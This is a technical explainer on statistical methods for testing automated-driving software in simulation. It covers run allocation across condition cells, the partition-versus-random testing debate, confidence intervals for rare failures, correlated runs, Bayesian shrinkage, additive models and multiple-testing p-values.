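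Adaptive methods revise the allocation as results arrive. *TS-Neyman* (2026) draws a set of standard deviations that are plausible given the results so far, then chooses where to sample next as if they were true. A cell with few runs sometimes gets a high draw, so the method continues to sample it. According to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), Étoré and Jourdain showed in 2010 that allocation based on estimated variability can converge on the optimum. But the estimate for a cell that fails once in a thousand runs will take thousands of runs to settle, and the company has about 200 per cell.

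If the aim is to locate bad cells, the company can use the pilot differently, as in the last row of the table. After the pilot's 50 runs per cell, it makes another 100 in every cell and splits the last 5,000 among the cells where the pilot found failures, usually about six. The bad cell has a 92% chance of being one of these, in which case it gets about 980 runs in total. If it isn't, it gets 150 runs, and the 100 made after the pilot almost certainly include a failure. Search methods that steer every run towards failures concentrate the testing much more.

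Allocating runs this way makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. If the tester pools all the runs within each cell, the estimate also comes out about a fifth too low. This happens because a cell that shows too few failures in the pilot by chance gets few further runs to correct the underestimate, while a cell that shows too many gets enough further runs to dilute the overestimate. The tester can avoid this bias by calculating one overall estimate from the pilot and another from the later runs, then combining them in proportions chosen beforehand. When the pilot estimate has a weight of one third, the variance is about 9% higher than with random sampling.

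### The dispute over dividing the inputs

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether dividing a program's inputs helps to find faults. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tests each class, while in random testing the tester ignores classes and draws from all inputs. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the argument to a 1978 book that recommended random testing for a program's final tests and a 1979 book that called it "probably the poorest" method.

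Duran and Ntafos compared partition testing with random testing by simulation in 1984. They invented programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 classes, and gave each class a 2% chance of failing on nearly every input and a 98% chance of failing on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing ran one test per class, and random testing ran the same number of tests on inputs chosen from anywhere. They found little difference between the methods, and 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 tests spread over the classes.

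This surprised many people, including Hamlet and Taylor. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), they looked for conditions under which partition testing would be clearly better. With the original settings, partition testing found at least one failure in 68% of their trials, against 58% for random testing. They varied how many classes had high failure rates, how high those rates were and how uniform the classes were. Across these variations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

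They also worked out the most favourable case for partition testing in a simpler model. All classes are the same size, one class contains all the failures, and each class gets one test. The table shows random testing's probability of finding a failure divided by partition testing's.

| Number of classes | Overall failure rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
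| 50 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | – | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The lowest ratio for a large number of classes is 0.63. With 1,000 classes and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the bad class must fail on every input, so partition testing is certain to find it. A thousand random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is close to 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. With fewer classes or rarer failures, the single test in the bad class will probably pass, and partition testing loses its advantage.

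Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor made the classes with high failure rates smaller, so that random tests seldom reached them. In the most favourable setting, it found a failure in 71% of trials, against 48% for random testing. Uniformity within classes mattered much less. Widening the range of failure rates in the high-failure classes from 90–100% to 20–100% reduced partition testing's effectiveness by at most 22%. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from testing more heavily where failures can occur.

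Their practical proposal was "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that is likely to be faulty, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer or one that a designer feels uneasy about. A vehicle tester could do the same with conditions that caused trouble in earlier versions. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) cites a proof that the tester only needs to know how the classes rank by failure rate, not the rates themselves. If classes with higher failure rates get more tests relative to their size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

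A tester who doesn't know where failures are likely can safely allocate runs in proportion to class size. Chen and colleagues report a proof that this allocation is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, and that no other allocation has this guarantee. With proportional allocation, the probability of finding no failures is the weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates, raised to the power *n*. With random testing, it is the weighted arithmetic mean raised to the same power, which is never smaller than the geometric one. Any other allocation gives some class less than its share, and could do worse than random testing if all the failures are in that class.

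The guarantee is weak. Chen and colleagues cite trials on published programs with planted errors, in which dividing the inputs into as many equal classes as there were tests raised the chance of finding a failure by 7.5% on average. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation makes partition testing, the stronger method, imitate a weaker one. Chen and colleagues reply that partition testing isn't always stronger, and that proportional allocation protects the tester when the classes turn out to be badly chosen.

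### What the comparisons measured

These results all concern the probability of finding at least one failure anywhere. That measure suits a program in which any failure would be new information. In the example, the company expects about 25 failures in 20,000 runs drawn from the operational profile, so it is practically certain to find at least one however it divides the runs. The four plans are equally good by this measure, because a failure on sand at noon counts as much as one in the bad cell.

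Hamlet and Taylor say that a class in which nearly every input fails has "immense value in debugging", because the programmer knows where to look and can reproduce the failure at will. The bad cell in the example fails in only 5% of its runs, but a tester who knows that the failures are on gravel under a low sun still has a much smaller area to search than one with a list of 25 unsorted failures. The negative results are therefore a good argument against expecting cells to reveal that a system has a fault, but only a weak argument against using them to locate it.

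Earlier theoretical comparisons of partition testing and random testing treated the failure rate of each class as a fixed number. Testers do not know these rates, and Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, showed that treating them as known systematically favours random testing. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of his result, if the rates are independent and have the same expected value in every class, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where *k* is the number of classes.

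An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 25 classes, one of which contains almost all the inputs, and each class independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Twenty-five random tests find a failure about 1% of the time, because nearly all of them land in the big class and repeat the same check. One test in each class finds a failure 22% of the time, because it checks all 25 classes.

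How many runs each cell should get depends on whether the software is as likely to have a fault in a rare condition as in a common one. For driving software this seems a fair assumption, perhaps even a cautious one, since developers have had fewer chances to find and fix faults in rare conditions. However, failures in rare conditions do less total harm in use because those conditions occur less often, and the chance of finding a failure doesn't reflect this.

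### Counting what remains after repair

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) evaluated testing methods by the failure rate that remains after testing and repair, instead of by the chance of finding a failure. Zhao and colleagues adapted this model to automated driving, replacing random testing with drives sampled from normal use and partition testing with tests of chosen scenarios.

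In its simplest form, all failures come from a single failure region, which the system encounters in use with probability *q* per run. If any test hits the region, the developers repair the fault completely and add no new ones. If no test hits it, the failure rate stays at *q*. After *t* runs drawn from the operational profile, the expected failure rate is therefore

*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ

Now suppose the region lies inside one cell of weight *w*, and the tester divides the runs equally among *n* cells. A run in that cell hits the region with probability *d* = *q*/*w*, and the cell gets *t*/*n* runs, so the expected failure rate is

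*q*(1 − *d*)ᵗᐟⁿ

For small *q* and *d*, the probability of missing the region is roughly 1 − *qt* when drawing from the operational profile and 1 − *qt*/(*wn*) with the equal split. The equal split is better if the cell is rarer than average (*w* < 1/*n*), and drawing from the profile is better if the cell is more common than average.

In the example, suppose the company can do only 2,000 runs and only failures in the bad cell count. An equal split puts 20 runs in that cell, and all of them pass with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. With runs drawn from the profile, *q* is 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%, and the probability of missing the fault is 0.99975²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.61. If the bad cell made up 5% of use instead, the equal split would still miss the fault with probability 0.36, but profile sampling would almost never miss it.

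| Plan for 2,000 runs | Chance of missing the fault, cell weight 0.5% | Cell weight 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Drawn from the operational profile | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Half of each | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The figure of 0.007 becomes 0.006 if the tester puts exactly 100 runs in the cell instead of leaving the number to chance.

A missed fault also matters more in the common cell, where it adds 0.25% to the overall failure rate, than in the rare cell, where it adds 0.025%. Averaged over hits and misses, the equal split leaves a failure rate of 0.009% from the rare cell, while profile sampling leaves 0.015%. From the common cell, the equal split leaves 0.09% and profile sampling leaves less than 0.002%. A tester who does not know which kind of cell is faulty therefore risks much more by neglecting common conditions than rare ones. Splitting the budget between the two plans removes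 most of that risk, but does moderately worse than the equal split if the fault is in a rare cell.

The model makes both plans look better than they would in practice, because it assumes that one failure is enough to find and completely repair the fault. A single rollover in an ordinary list of failures may not point to a fault at all. The model also assumes that every run takes the same resources. Frankl and colleagues show that, for small probabilities, a method whose tests take more resources does better only if its number of tests multiplied by its chance of hitting the region per test is still larger than the other method's. In simulation, a run on gravel takes about as much computation as a run on sand, so the extra effort is mostly in defining the cells.

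With several failure regions, the better plan can change as testing goes on. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 classes, each containing one failure region. One region causes a failure once in 1,000 uses, and the other 19 each cause one in 10,000. Partition testing is good at finding the first region but almost never finds the others. After 400 tests, random testing is more likely to have found at least one region (69% against 64%), but partition testing leaves a lower failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%) because it usually finds the region that causes the most failures. The two failure rates are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, random testing has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while partition testing has reduced it only to 0.19%.

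The tester cannot calculate when to switch, because that depends on faults nobody has found yet. But a long series of runs in the same cells without a new kind of failure is a reason to move some of the remaining runs elsewhere, even if those cells revealed many failures at first.

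## Estimating the failure rate of a cell with few or no failures

Many cells will have few or no failures however the company divides its runs. The 80 cells that passed all 200 runs in the equal split may still be unsafe, since a cell that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of passing all 200.

### An upper bound after zero failures

Take one cell alone. If its failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability reaches 5%:

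(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 200 runs the bound is 1.49%. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It gives 3/200 = 1.5%, fifteen times the true rate of an ordinary cell in the example.

A test record with no failures is strong evidence against a very high failure rate but weak evidence against a moderately high one. A cell with a 5% failure rate has a 0.004% chance of passing 200 runs in a row. At a 1% failure rate, which is ten times the ordinary rate, the chance is 13%.

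Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of runs needed for a tighter bound. To show that one cell's rate is below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For 100 cells that makes about 300,000 runs, fifteen times its whole test. Even then the company would probably not succeed, because every run has to pass. A cell with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass all 2,995 runs only 5% of the time, and for a 90% chance the true rate would have to be about 0.0035%. A single failure raises the number of runs needed for that cell to about 4,740.

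Testing parts of the system separately can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. In one of its simplified examples, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The paper adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection to each sensor's record, which gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss in about 0.001% of encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss.

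The saving depends on sensors failing independently, which is least plausible in the conditions that raise a cell's failure rate. Suppose each of three sensors misses 0.2% of pedestrians, but all the misses happen in the 1% of encounters with heavy spray, where each sensor independently misses 20%. At least two sensors then miss in 10.4% of encounters with spray, or 0.104% of all encounters. Assuming independence across all encounters would give 0.0012%, almost 90 times too low. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by such shared causes, but this again leaves the tester with small counts in some cells.

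### Intervals for small counts

When a cell has *k* failures, with *k* above zero, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation above to give a lower limit on the failure rate as well as an upper one. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The bad cell (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h) had 10 failures in 200 runs, which gives an interval from 2.4% to 9.0%.

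The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, each equal to √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate. After zero failures the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at *p̂*. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed one, which gives the limits

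(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*k*(1 − *k*/*n*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

The Jeffreys interval adds half a failure and half a pass to the observed counts and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution of plausible failure rates.

| 95% interval | 0 failures in 200 | 3 in 200 | 10 in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.2% to 3.2% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.5% to 4.3% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
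| Jeffreys | 0% to 1.2% | 0.4% to 3.9% | 2.6% to 8.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 4.3% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

The Clopper–Pearson limit after zero failures is 1.8% rather than 1.5% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% risk of error at each end. The cell with 3 failures has a true rate of 0.1%. Only the Wald interval contains that rate, but it also contains negative rates, which are impossible. Among 100 cells, it is normal for a few intervals to miss the true rate. Correcting for the number of cells is a separate problem.

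Researchers disagree about which interval to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models, compares intervals on simulated pass-or-fail data, scoring each by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. Jeffreys and Wilson intervals scored best. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) tested samples of 10 to 250 and found that Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both did well, while Wald intervals in some cases contained the true value no more than 60% of the time. However, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the Wilson interval unsound, because a 95% Wilson interval contains the true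 rate 95% of the time only on average over all possible rates. It recommends Clopper–Pearson, which contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is.

Their objection matters for rare failures. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.088% has an 84% chance of passing all 200 runs, in which case the Wilson interval contains the true rate. After one failure, the interval starts at 0.0883%, just above the true rate, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. Anglin's simulations could not have revealed this, because the lowest error rate they included was 5%. Still, the problem here is that the lower limit is too high. The Wilson interval's upper limits are practically the same as Clopper–Pearson's, so a tester who only needs an upper bound on the failure rate loses little by using it.

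### A sample-size formula for common events

Testers can also choose the number of runs per cell before the test. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* gives the formula

*n* = ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

where *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the observed and true rates, and *δ* is the acceptable risk of a larger gap. It comes from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 and Hoeffding generalised, under which the probability of a gap of *ε* or more is at most 2 · exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

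With *ε* = 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) and *δ* = 0.05, the result is about 1.8 million runs per cell. One computer would need about 350 years to test 100 cells at one minute per run.

The number is so large because the inequality has to hold at every failure rate, including 50%, where outcomes vary most. The variance of a single run is 0.25 at a failure rate of 50% but only 0.001 at 0.1%. At a true rate of 0.1%, 4,000 runs would be enough to keep the observed rate within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate with a probability of 98%. The estimate would still be imprecise, since the permitted error is as large as the rate itself. The formula requires far fewer excess runs for common events. For a rate near 50% and an *ε* of 5 percentage points, it gives 738 runs, about twice as many as the usual normal approximation.

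Clopper–Pearson intervals need fewer runs than Hoeffding's inequality for the same precision. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that they always lie inside the intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, and *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves the same for another published method. For an *ε* of one percentage point, Budde and colleagues calculate that Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701.

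*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* also states, without a proof, that this many runs per cell keeps the gap within *ε* in every cell with probability 1 − *δ*. That probability applies to each cell separately, and the probability that the gap exceeds *ε* in at least one of *m* cells can be as high as the sum of their separate probabilities. To cover all the cells together, the tester should divide *δ* by *m*. The formula then becomes ln(2*m*/*δ*)/(2*ε*²), or 4.1 million runs per cell for 100 cells.

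The missing factor matters if failures are common. If all 100 cells failed half the time, the original 1.8 million runs per cell would leave a 48% chance, not 5%, that at least one observed rate was off by more than 0.1 points. If all the rates are near 0.1%, the original number of runs is already so much larger than needed that the factor makes no practical difference.

The paper's case study ran one simulation for each of 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. With one run per cell and *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives *ε* = 136 percentage points. One run per cell may be enough to map where a car can physically swerve in time, since neighbouring combinations usually have similar outcomes, but it is too few to measure a cell's failure rate.

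The paper also proposes to stop testing once the Wilson interval in every cell has a half-width of at most *ε*. For *ε* = 0.001, a cell without failures reaches this point after 1,917 runs, about a thousandth of the number from the formula. Budde and colleagues show that stopping as soon as an interval is narrow enough is unreliable, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. A lucky series of passes both lowers the estimate and narrows the interval, so testing tends to stop when the estimate is too low. They found that only two of ten simulation tools that let users specify a precision used a sound method by default. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. The tester can also allot part of the permitted error to a pilot and plan the main test for the least favourable rate that the pilot has not ruled out.

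### Failures per kilometre or per hour

A tester who counts distance or time instead of runs needs a different model. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per kilometre, the number of failures over *T* kilometres follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k* failures) = (*λT*)ᵏ · e^(−*λT*) / *k*!

If a cell has no failures in *T* hours of testing, solving e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 for the failure rate *λ* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*T*. In an example from Werling and colleagues, 2,000 hours of driving produce no lane-keeping failures, so this bound is 0.0015 failures per hour. They instead use (*k* + 1)/*T*, where *k* is the number of failures, and get 0.0005 failures per hour, which is the average of the plausible rates rather than an upper bound.

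A failure rate per kilometre must use the distance the vehicle actually drove. Suppose each complete run in the bad cell covers half a kilometre and the 10 rollovers happen halfway through on average. The total is then 97.5 km instead of 100 km, and the rate is 0.10 failures per kilometre, with an exact 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.19. The difference in distance is small here but grows if failures are more frequent or come earlier in the run.

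Counting distance also lets one long drive contribute to several cells, as long as the tester assigns kilometres and failures to cells by the same rule. The choice of unit matters most when speed is one of the conditions. If two cells have the same failure rate per kilometre but average speeds of 5 and 45 km/h, the faster one has nine times as many failures per hour.

### Runs that share a map or a random seed

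All of these calculations assume independent runs. If the company made the 200 runs in each cell on only 10 maps, the 20 runs on each map may be much the same test, because the vehicle crosses the same ground each time. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives an extreme case from computer networking, in which a million data packets from one simulated network, with one layout and one random seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random choices), amount to a single independent observation.

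The loss of information depends on *ρ*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between maps. With *B* runs per map, sharing maps multiplies the variance of the observed rate by the design effect:

1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.9, and the 200 runs carry as much information as 69 independent ones. The upper bound for a clean cell rises from 1.5% to about 4.3%. For the bad cell, Anglin's method puts this effective sample size into the Wilson formula, which gives an interval from 1.8% to 12.9%. The variation between maps is uncertain because there are so few of them. Anglin's further correction for this reduces the effective sample to 52 runs and widens the interval, which then runs from 1.6% to 14.6%. In Anglin's simulations of text classifiers, with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, this correction raised the coverage of a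 simplified Wilson interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

In a cell without failures, the tester cannot estimate *ρ*, because every run on every map passed. Resampling the runs doesn't help, since every new sample would also contain only passes. The tester can take *ρ* from other cells or assume the worst case, *ρ* = 1, in which the 200 runs count as only 10 and the upper bound is 26%. If the simulator can generate terrain, a better solution is to use a new map for every run.

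The usual calculations can be badly wrong when failures share a cause. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) forecasts yearly failure counts for groups of disk drives of the same model. Ranges that should have contained 95% of the counts contained only 44% when the forecasts ignored unusually good and bad years, and 92% when they allowed for them. In simulation tests of vehicles, a faulty batch of maps could affect many runs in the same way.

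Testers therefore need to record what their runs share. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an experiment in which a simulated vehicle with false perceptions had to make a crossing, with about 50 valid runs in each of 200 fault conditions. The experimenters did not save each run's random seed, so nobody can check whether any runs used the same random sequence. Even with 50 independent runs, a condition without a collision would have an upper bound of 5.8% on its collision rate.

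They also discarded and repeated runs in which the simulator crashed. This is reasonable if the crashes have nothing to do with the vehicle, but a violent collision might crash the simulator. If 200 runs pass and the simulator crashes in another 5, the observed failure rate could be anything from 0% to 2.4%, depending on how many of those 5 were vehicle failures. Krishnamachari recommends choosing the exclusion rule in advance and reporting how many runs it removed.

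### Learning from the other cells

Results from the other 99 cells also help estimate each cell's failure rate. If nearly all of them have very low failure rates, a cell with 2 failures in 200 runs probably has a true failure rate below the observed 1%.

To use this information, the tester chooses a prior, which is a distribution of plausible failure rates before any results from the cell. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to *p*^(*α*−1) · (1 − *p*)^(*β*−1). The probability of *k* failures in *n* runs is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with *α* + *k* in place of *α* and *β* + *n* − *k* in place of *β*. Its mean is the beta-binomial estimate:

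(*α* + *k*) / (*α* + *β* + *n*)

The prior thus has the same effect as *α* failures in *s* = *α* + *β* imaginary runs. If *m* is the prior mean, the estimate is a weighted average of *m* and the observed rate, with weights *s*/(*s* + *n*) and *n*/(*s* + *n*).

Werling and colleagues' estimate, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), is the special case of one imaginary failure in two runs. That is a cautious choice for a single sensor with 1,000 trials. But over 100 cells it adds 100 imaginary failures, and the company's average estimate would be 0.66%, four times the observed rate of 0.165%.

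A prior based on the other cells avoids this. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0.165% and the weight of 400 runs, so that it adds 400 runs and 0.66 failures to each cell's data. A cell with 2 failures in 200 runs then has an estimated rate of 2.66/600 = 0.44% instead of 1%. A cell with no failures has an estimated rate of 0.11%, very close to its true rate. But the bad cell, with 10 failures in 200 runs, has an estimated rate of only 10.66/600 = 1.8%, when its true rate is 5%.

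With these estimates, the mean gap between the estimated and true rates across all 100 cells falls from 0.18 to 0.08 percentage points. But in the bad cell, where the observed rate happens to be exactly right, the gap grows from zero to 3.2 points.

The same caution applies to published tests of such methods. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) estimated how well a hospital's prediction model worked for patients of different race, age and sex. Their sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. Pulling each group's estimate towards the overall average made the estimates much more accurate, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. But the paper measured accuracy by the average error over groups, which can fall even if the estimate for one exceptional group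 gets much worse.

The weight of 400 runs was an assumption, but empirical Bayes methods estimate the weight, *s*, from how much the cells differ. In the beta-binomial model, the variance of the failure counts is 1 + (*n* − 1)/(*s* + 1) times what chance alone would produce, where *n* is the number of runs per cell. In the company's results, it is 3.7 times the chance level, so *s* is about 70, and the estimate for the bad cell rises to 3.7%. The James–Stein estimator, an older method that Herlihy and colleagues also tested, gives the same estimate. If the tester leaves the bad cell out, however, *s* is about 920, so this one cell in 100 largely determines how far the estimates for all the others move towards the average.

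### Two kinds of cell

The beta prior handles the bad cell poorly because one smooth distribution has to describe 99 similar cells and one very different one. A two-group prior treats them separately. Suppose that 1% of cells have a failure rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 0.1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a cell is bad after *k* failures in *n* runs are

(0.01/0.99) × (0.05/0.001)ᵏ × (0.95/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

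Each failure multiplies the odds that the cell is bad by 50, and each pass reduces them by about 5%. These reductions compound, so over 200 runs the probability that the cell is bad is only 6% with three failures, but 77% with four.

| Failures in 200 runs | Beta-binomial estimate | Probability that the cell is bad | Two-group estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.11% | under 0.01% | 0.10% |
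| 2 | 0.44% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.61% | 6% | 0.39% |
| 4 | 0.78% | 77% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.8% | over 99.99% | 5.0% |

The two-group estimate is the average of 5% and 0.1%, weighted by the probability that the cell has each rate. It leaves the bad cell's rate at 5% and still classifies the cells with two or three failures as probably ordinary.

The estimate does so well partly because its prior contains the true rates, which a real tester would not know. If the tester assumed that bad cells fail 2% of the time, three failures would give a 65% probability that the cell is bad, instead of 6%, because 3 in 200 is close to 2% and far below 5%. If the tester put the ordinary rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the probability after four failures would fall from 77% to 20%. The estimate also cannot exceed 5%, even for a cell that fails in 40 of its 200 runs.

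It would be safer to spread the bad group over a range of rates and repeat the calculation with different assumptions. Another option is conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with the tester's assumptions.

### Adding up terrain, light and speed

Neither prior takes account of which conditions the cells share. A gravel cell has 19 others on the same terrain, and their results should be more relevant to it than results from sand. An additive model uses this information by giving each condition its own effect:

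log(failure rate) = baseline + terrain effect + light effect + speed effect

For the company's 100 cells, the model estimates only 12 numbers: a baseline, four differences between terrains, three between sun bands and four between speed bands. If gravel tripled the failure rate at every speed and in every sun band, all 4,000 gravel runs would help measure that effect. Even a gravel cell without failures could then have a fairly precise estimate.

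In the example, however, gravel does no harm without low sun and a speed of 20 to 30 km/h. On average, the equal split produces 29.8 failures, of which 13.8 are on gravel, 14.8 under low sun and 13.8 at 20 to 30 km/h. When every cell has the same number of runs, the fitted count in a cell is the product of its three totals divided by the square of the overall total. For the bad cell that is

13.8 × 14.8 × 13.8 / 29.8² = 3.2 failures

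or a rate of 1.6% instead of 5%. The model assigns many of the remaining failures to neighbouring cells. The 11 cells that share two of the three conditions with the bad cell have fitted rates of about 0.5%, five times their true rate. A tester reading these results would think that gravel, low sun and moderate speed each raise the risk somewhat, when none of them does so alone.

Engineers often justify leaving out interactions (combined effects) on the principle that single conditions and simple interactions dominate most systems. Werling and colleagues use this principle to choose which influences on a sensor to study, but one of their examples shows how a tester can miss an interaction. In the example, four factors might affect the distance at which a sensor detects another vehicle. Changing one factor at a time, over 100 trials, reveals no clear effect of the other vehicle's angle, because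 the trials vary the angle only at low speed, where its own effect and its interaction with speed cancel out. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values takes 96 trials and reveals the effect.

Adding a term for every pair of conditions would solve most of the problem in the company's case. With the average counts, the fitted rate in the bad cell rises to about 4.5%. But the model would have 52 parameters to estimate from about 30 failures, and roughly four in ten pairs would have no failures.

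Herlihy and colleagues include a term for every full combination as well as for each single attribute, and control the number of terms with a penalty. Their method minimises

Σ (fitted rate − observed rate)² / variance + *λ* · Σ |size of term|

With *λ* = 0, each group keeps its own observed rate, and with a very large *λ*, all groups share one rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by checking predictions on data left out of the fit. This approach has a fair chance of isolating the bad cell, since one large term can explain its failures without raising the estimates for its neighbours. A vehicle tester would have to change the weights, though, because Herlihy and colleagues assume that single observations vary equally in all groups, whereas the variance of a run in the bad cell is almost 50 times that of an ordinary run.

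They also test whether adding terms improves the fit, but a negative result may only reflect a lack of data. In the hospital data, such tests found no differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who returned within 30 days. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to tell whether the model worked equally well for everyone. The company should therefore also compare the observed and fitted counts in each cell. In the bad cell, the additive model fits 3.2 failures where 10 were observed, which would show that the model is missing something.

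## Telling bad cells from chance when many are compared

In the company's test, 20 of the 100 cells had at least one failure, most of them by chance. A cell with a true failure rate of 0.1% has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs, so about 18 of the 99 ordinary cells should do so. On average, 1.7 of them should fail twice or more, giving an observed rate at least ten times the true one. A tester who investigates every cell with two or more failures will therefore investigate at least one ordinary cell in 83% of such tests.

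### p-values and the reference rate

A p-value measures how surprising a cell's failures would be if nothing were wrong with it. It is the probability that a cell whose true rate equals the reference rate *p*₀ would have at least the observed number of failures, *k*, in *n* runs:

p-value = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*₀ʲ · (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

| Failures in 200 runs | p-value against a rate of 0.1% | Cells in the company's test |
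| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 |

In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) calls a p-value valid if, when nothing is wrong, its chance of being at or below any level *c* is at most *c*. A tester who examines one cell and flags it if its valid p-value is 0.05 or below therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

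A p-value is not the probability that a cell is ordinary. The cell with 3 failures has a p-value of about 0.1%, but its chance of being ordinary was 94% in the earlier two-group calculation. Three failures in 200 runs are rare both in an ordinary cell and in one that fails 5% of the time, and ordinary cells are far more numerous.

The tester can use a fixed requirement as the reference rate. If the company allows no cell to fail more than 1% of the time, the bad cell (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h) has a p-value of 0.00004 against that limit, and no other cell has a p-value nearly as small. The tester can also compare each cell with the failure rate in the other cells. This works without an agreed requirement, but if the vehicle failed equally often everywhere, no cell would stand out, however dangerous the vehicle was.

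Comparing a cell with all the others can also miss a weakness, because one bad cell raises the reference rate for the rest. When the cell with 3 failures is tested, the other 99 cells have 30 failures in 19,800 runs, a rate of 0.15%, which gives a p-value of 0.0037. Removing the bad cell from those 99 lowers the reference rate to 0.10% and the p-value to 0.0012. It makes sense to remove an obviously bad cell from the reference and recalculate.

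The failure rate in the other cells is also an estimate. Fisher's exact test allows for this by taking the total of 33 failures as given and calculating the probability that a given cell would get 3 or more if the failures fell on the runs at random, which is 0.0043. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used the test for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a scenario violated both of two requirements. The calculations below instead use a fixed reference rate of 0.1%.

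### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

The familywise error rate is the probability of flagging at least one cell whose failure rate is no higher than the reference rate. According to *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control* (Karmakar, Heller and Rosset, 2025), researchers control this rate in fields such as clinical trials and particle physics, where even one false claim is unacceptable.

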